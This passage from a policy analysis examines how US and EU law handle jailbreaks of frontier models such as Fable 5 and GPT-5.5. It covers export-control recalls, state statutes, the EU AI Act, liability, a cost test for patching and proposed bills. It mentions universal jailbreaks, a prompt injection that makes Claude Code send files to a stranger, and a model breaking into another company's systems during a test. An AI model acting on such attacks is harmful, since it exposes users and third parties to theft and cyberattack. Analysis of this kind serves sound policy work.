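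The second reason is cooperation. Sacks said Anthropic had rejected a reasonable safety request, while a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable 5 order. If Anthropic did refuse to fix a known flaw, that would be a fair reason to treat it more strictly than a company that was fixing its own. But Anthropic had also worked with officials before its launch, and it hasn't confirmed that it refused a repair. It had at most about a day to respond before the order, while OpenAI and AISI had several rounds of testing to find and fix jailbreaks. OpenAI had also seen Anthropic's suspension, a clear warning, before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

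The suspected third reason is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. Sacks denied any connection. The blogger Manton Reece, responding to Sacks's post, accepted that Sacks might be right but thought the mistrust between the two sides must have influenced the decision (Reece, 2026). That is plausible, but it is inferred from the timing, and no published document or named official supports it. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is weak evidence against it. It shows that officials were also willing to hold back a model from a company without that dispute, but by then the administration was already facing questions about why only Anthropic had been affected.

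The public record supports a narrower charge. In June, officials required Anthropic to fix a narrow jailbreak to government testers' satisfaction before Fable 5 could return. They are not known to have set a similar condition for GPT-5.5, even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak and couldn't verify the fix. Mythos 5's greater capability might justify the difference. To show that it did, officials would have to publish the standard they used, both models' results against it, and what each jailbreak let an attacker do.

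## What the law requires and what other rules could require

None of the US or EU rules that apply to models like Fable 5 requires developers to build flawless safeguards or patch every jailbreak. Most require a developer to assess severe risks, publish how it manages them, and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline using an export-control power that sets no standard for safeguards, so officials decided for themselves how good Anthropic's repair had to be.

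### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), ten days before the suspension. The order has the NSA's director decide which models have cyber capabilities that make them "covered frontier models". It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The same part of the order bars its use to authorize mandatory licenses, preclearance or permits.

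Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, long before the framework was due. Even if the framework had been in place, Anthropic could have declined to take part. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or set a standard for any model's safeguards.

The order did direct the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. Companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). If Fable 5 found a flaw in a hospital's record system, Gold Eagle could confirm the flaw, rank it against others and help distribute the patch. But the order gives Gold Eagle no role in fixing a jailbreak of Fable 5.

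The main federal agreement since then is also voluntary. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, they committed to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. The controls are supposed to find problems and resolve them promptly. That comes close to a promise to patch, but the accord sets no technical standard or penalty. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place a month later.

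### Export controls as a way to recall a model

Commerce's June 12 letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a rule on military-intelligence uses by a set group of countries, including Russia and China, and the other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the letter restricted foreign nationals of every country, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

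The main legal doubt is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under the rules, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" the technology or its source code to that person. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's parameters or code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can sometimes work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good argument about ordinary users, but it doesn't help Anthropic's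 foreign engineers who work with the parameters directly, because the essay accepts that giving someone the parameters probably is a release.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible, although he calls the facts murky. He has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items.

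No court has settled the question. Legion, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian engineers in Canada, sued on June 23 (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Commerce could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and neither side would know whether it was lawful.

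Even if the letter was lawful, export controls are a poor tool for recalling a faulty model because they depend on who receives the model, not how well its safeguards work. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving an American ransomware gang while shutting out a Canadian hospital. The rules also exempt widely disseminated software, which would make an open-weight model hard to control after publication.

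The controls came with no test for lifting them either. In a June 26 letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. "Appropriate" is a lower bar than flawless, but a developer can't tell from the word what it has to do. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's main complaint is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. An article in War on the Rocks adds that officials needed a structured process for testing the evidence, even if they were right about the danger.

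### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois directly regulate the developers of the largest models. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

Only California's SB 53 was in force when Anthropic released Fable 5. It requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

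The law lets each developer choose its safeguards but requires it to follow its own framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework to patch every jailbreak, California could penalize it for breaking that promise, but the law doesn't require Anthropic to make that promise.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also covers a fairly narrow set of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a jailbroken model but directed each step personally, the attack might not count, however much damage it did. Amazon's jailbreak, which caused no known harm, would not have been a critical safety incident.

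California's law is stricter than the severity scales for jailbreaks on one point. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a large AI model. Anthropic couldn't use that exception by showing that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model with minor jailbreaks could still have met that standard. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

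Illinois added outside checks in SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed. The governor signed the act in July, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor examines whether the developer substantially complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could find that a company ignored jailbreak reports that its own framework required it to investigate, but wouldn't have to certify that no jailbreak existed.

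### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU regulates safeguards more directly. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find and reduce systemic risks
- assess and mitigate those risks
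- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate risks, not to eliminate them. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in 2025, gives more detail. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Before release, they must decide whether the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to reduce it or else restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

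The code always requires signatories to assess the risk from offensive cyber capability, the kind of danger officials saw in Fable 5. A narrow jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would barely change the assessment. A universal jailbreak of a Mythos-class model might make the risk unacceptable, and then the developer couldn't simply keep selling the model while it worked on a repair.

The EU also has a recall power written for AI models, which the US lacks. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act allowed the Commission to use these powers only from August 2, 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned.

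### What the EU requires of ordinary software

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and that this is a fact of engineering rather than a national security crisis. Software law partly supports this argument, because it allows flaws that nobody has found, but it is becoming much stricter about flaws a company knows about.

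Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a company may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This rule doesn't cover flaws that nobody has discovered or that an attacker couldn't use under practical conditions. In the earlier example of the file server with a missing check, the maker couldn't start selling the server once it knew that strangers could read customers' files. If the maker learned of the flaw after the sale, it would have to repair the server without delay, in view of the risk. This duty lasts for a support period, normally at least five years. So the EU doesn't require zero flaws even in ordinary software, which programmers can often repair completely.

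Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

It is unclear whether the act covers a hosted model. The act applies to hardware and software products, and to any remote processing that the maker designed and that the product needs in order to work. Someone who uses Fable 5 on a website is probably using an online service outside the act. But Claude Code is a program that customers install, and it can't work without a model running on remote servers, so a regulator could treat the model as part of that product.

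Jailbreaks fit the Cyber Resilience Act even less easily. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, but its requirements mostly protect the product itself and the data in it. If hidden text in a document tricked Claude Code into sending a customer's files to a stranger, that would look like an ordinary security flaw. But if a user talked the model into writing ransomware, the victim would be a third party, and Claude Code and its data would be unharmed. A future rule on jailbreaks could be modeled on the act, but the act itself is a weak basis for requiring developers to fix them today.

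### Negligence and strict liability

A developer can also be liable for harm without breaking any AI statute. Suppose a gang uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. Under negligence, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and caused the harm as a result. Under strict liability, the hospital wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but in most product cases it would still have to prove that the product was defective.

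Either way, the developer would probably argue that the gang caused the harm. Courts don't always accept that defense when a crime was foreseeable, and a company that had warned the public how dangerous its model was would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

The EU has extended strict liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, including software provided as an online service, so it should apply to new hosted models. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. But a maker that still controls its product can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep it safe, and a criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability.

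Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. If the attack on the hospital injured a patient, the patient might have a claim, but the hospital would not. A court would also have to decide whether the jailbreak made the model defective, and people may not be entitled to expect a model that nobody can jailbreak.

### When a patch is worth its cost

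Negligence depends on what reasonable care means. In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed it as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. Because a patch seldom removes a risk completely, P should be how much the patch lowers that probability.

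Suppose a patch for a jailbreak costs $300,000 in engineers' time and blocks 500,000 more harmless requests a year. If each blocked request takes a minute of a user's time, worth $1, the total burden is $800,000. The patch lowers the chance that attackers will use the jailbreak to cause $50 million in damage that year from 3% to 1%. It therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. Because this is more than the $800,000 burden, the developer should make the patch.

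If attackers could get nearly the same help from another model, the patch might lower the chance of harm only from 3% to 2.9%. It would then prevent an expected loss of $50,000, far less than the patch costs, and the developer could reasonably leave the jailbreak unpatched. A duty to patch every flaw, "big or small", would require the patch in both cases because it ignores the cost of patching (B).

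The formula works less well for catastrophes. Suppose a jailbreak could contribute to an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. A patch that lowers the probability by one in a million is worth $1 million, while one that lowers it by one in 10 million is worth $100,000. If the patch costs something between those amounts, the developer should make it in the first case and can skip it in the second, but nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart. Someone who put the figure at one in a thousand would justify a precaution costing almost $1 billion, which might mean not releasing the model at all.

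Even with a reliable probability, the formula gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion the same weight as a certain loss of $1 million. Many people would pay more than $1 million to avoid that risk if society might not recover from the loss.

A developer also can't pay damages larger than its assets. Suppose an $800,000 patch lowers the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000, and the developer has $50 billion in assets. The patch reduces society's expected loss by $10 million but the developer's by only $500,000, so the developer would save money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer might not cover $1 trillion either. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary ransomware than to catastrophes, which call for rules that apply before the harm occurs.

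### Six possible rules

Lawmakers who want to go beyond current law could choose from at least six rules. The table shows what each might have required of the two models, given what outsiders know about them.

| Rule | Who could check it | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Closest proposal or existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero flaws | Anyone could disprove it, but nobody could confirm it | No release | No release | The broadest reading of Sacks's post |
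| No known serious flaws | A regulator with access to test results | Release, unless AISI's incomplete jailbreak counted as serious | No release until the repair of the universal jailbreak worked | The Cyber Resilience Act, for software |
| Repair deadlines by severity | An independent grader who retests the model | A note in the records or an urgent patch, depending on the grade | An urgent patch | CNAS's graded government response |
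| Minimum cost to break | Outside testers with a fixed budget | Depends on the budget | At least one early version fails if the minimum exceeds six expert hours | FAR.AI's minimum standard |
| Reasonable care with outside audit | An independent auditor | Written reasons for the release and a working process for reports | The same, plus evidence that the final safeguards worked | Illinois's SB 315 |
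| Liability for harm | A court, after the harm | Nothing in June, since nobody had shown any harm | Nothing, unless someone proved harm | The EU's Product Liability Directive |

Requiring flawless safeguards has little support among lawmakers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and none, as described there, includes such a requirement. Reddie warns that rules that assume perfect technical control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models at all.

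A ban on releasing models with known serious flaws is more realistic, but its effect depends on who must confirm that a repair works. OpenAI knew about AISI's universal jailbreak before it released GPT-5.5 and believed it had fixed the problem. It could have released the model on schedule under a rule that accepted the developer's word, but a rule requiring outside confirmation would have made it wait until AISI received a version it could test. The rule could also require regular testing, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for software, so that developers couldn't avoid the ban by not looking for flaws.

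Repair deadlines would let a developer keep selling the model while it worked on most patches. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so Anthropic would have met a 30-day deadline without taking the model offline. The clock should start only when the developer has enough detail to reproduce the jailbreak. If it started with a vague phone call, most of the time could pass before the developer had that detail.

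Regulators could require that safeguards take a minimum amount of effort to break, but they would have to choose that amount. If safeguards had to withstand 40 hours of expert work, the version of GPT-5.5 that AISI broke in six hours would fail. Fable 5 would be a borderline case, since AISI's jailbreak was still incomplete after about two days. Testers would also have to repeat the test as attack tools improved.

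Audits don't need a single number, because an auditor can consider the known jailbreaks, the side effects of a patch and the developer's reasons together. But "reasonable" may come to mean whatever the largest companies already do. Under the White House accord, the companies hire the auditors. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would also use outside evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as this didn't affect their independence.

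Anthropic's bill would also limit when the government could stop a release. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report a threat to Commerce, which would then have to convince a federal judge in Washington to stop the release. The threat would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, and it would have to risk $1 billion in damage, or death or injury to more than 50 people. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have fallen far short of that threshold. Anthropic benefits from a high threshold, but a hearing would also have forced officials to produce the evidence that outsiders still haven't seen.

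Other bills would make a release easier to stop:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would set government safety standards, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
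- The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review each of the most powerful models before release, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model capable of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

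None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The proposals would give officials a clearer legal basis for acting than export controls do, but that alone wouldn't settle how serious a jailbreak has to be before officials act. An official who grants licenses could still insist on a flawless model unless the law defined an acceptable one.

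Liability would leave the decision to patch with the developer, which knows the most about its model. The SAFE AI Act includes a liability rule, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as covering unintended actions that models take against third parties. That description fits a model that breaks into another company's systems during a test better than one that a criminal has jailbroken. To cover jailbreaks, lawmakers would have to decide how to divide the loss between the developer and the attacker, who may be impossible to find. Victims would also have to show that the attack depended on a jailbroken model, and they might be unable to prove which model the attacker used if the developer had kept no record of the conversations.
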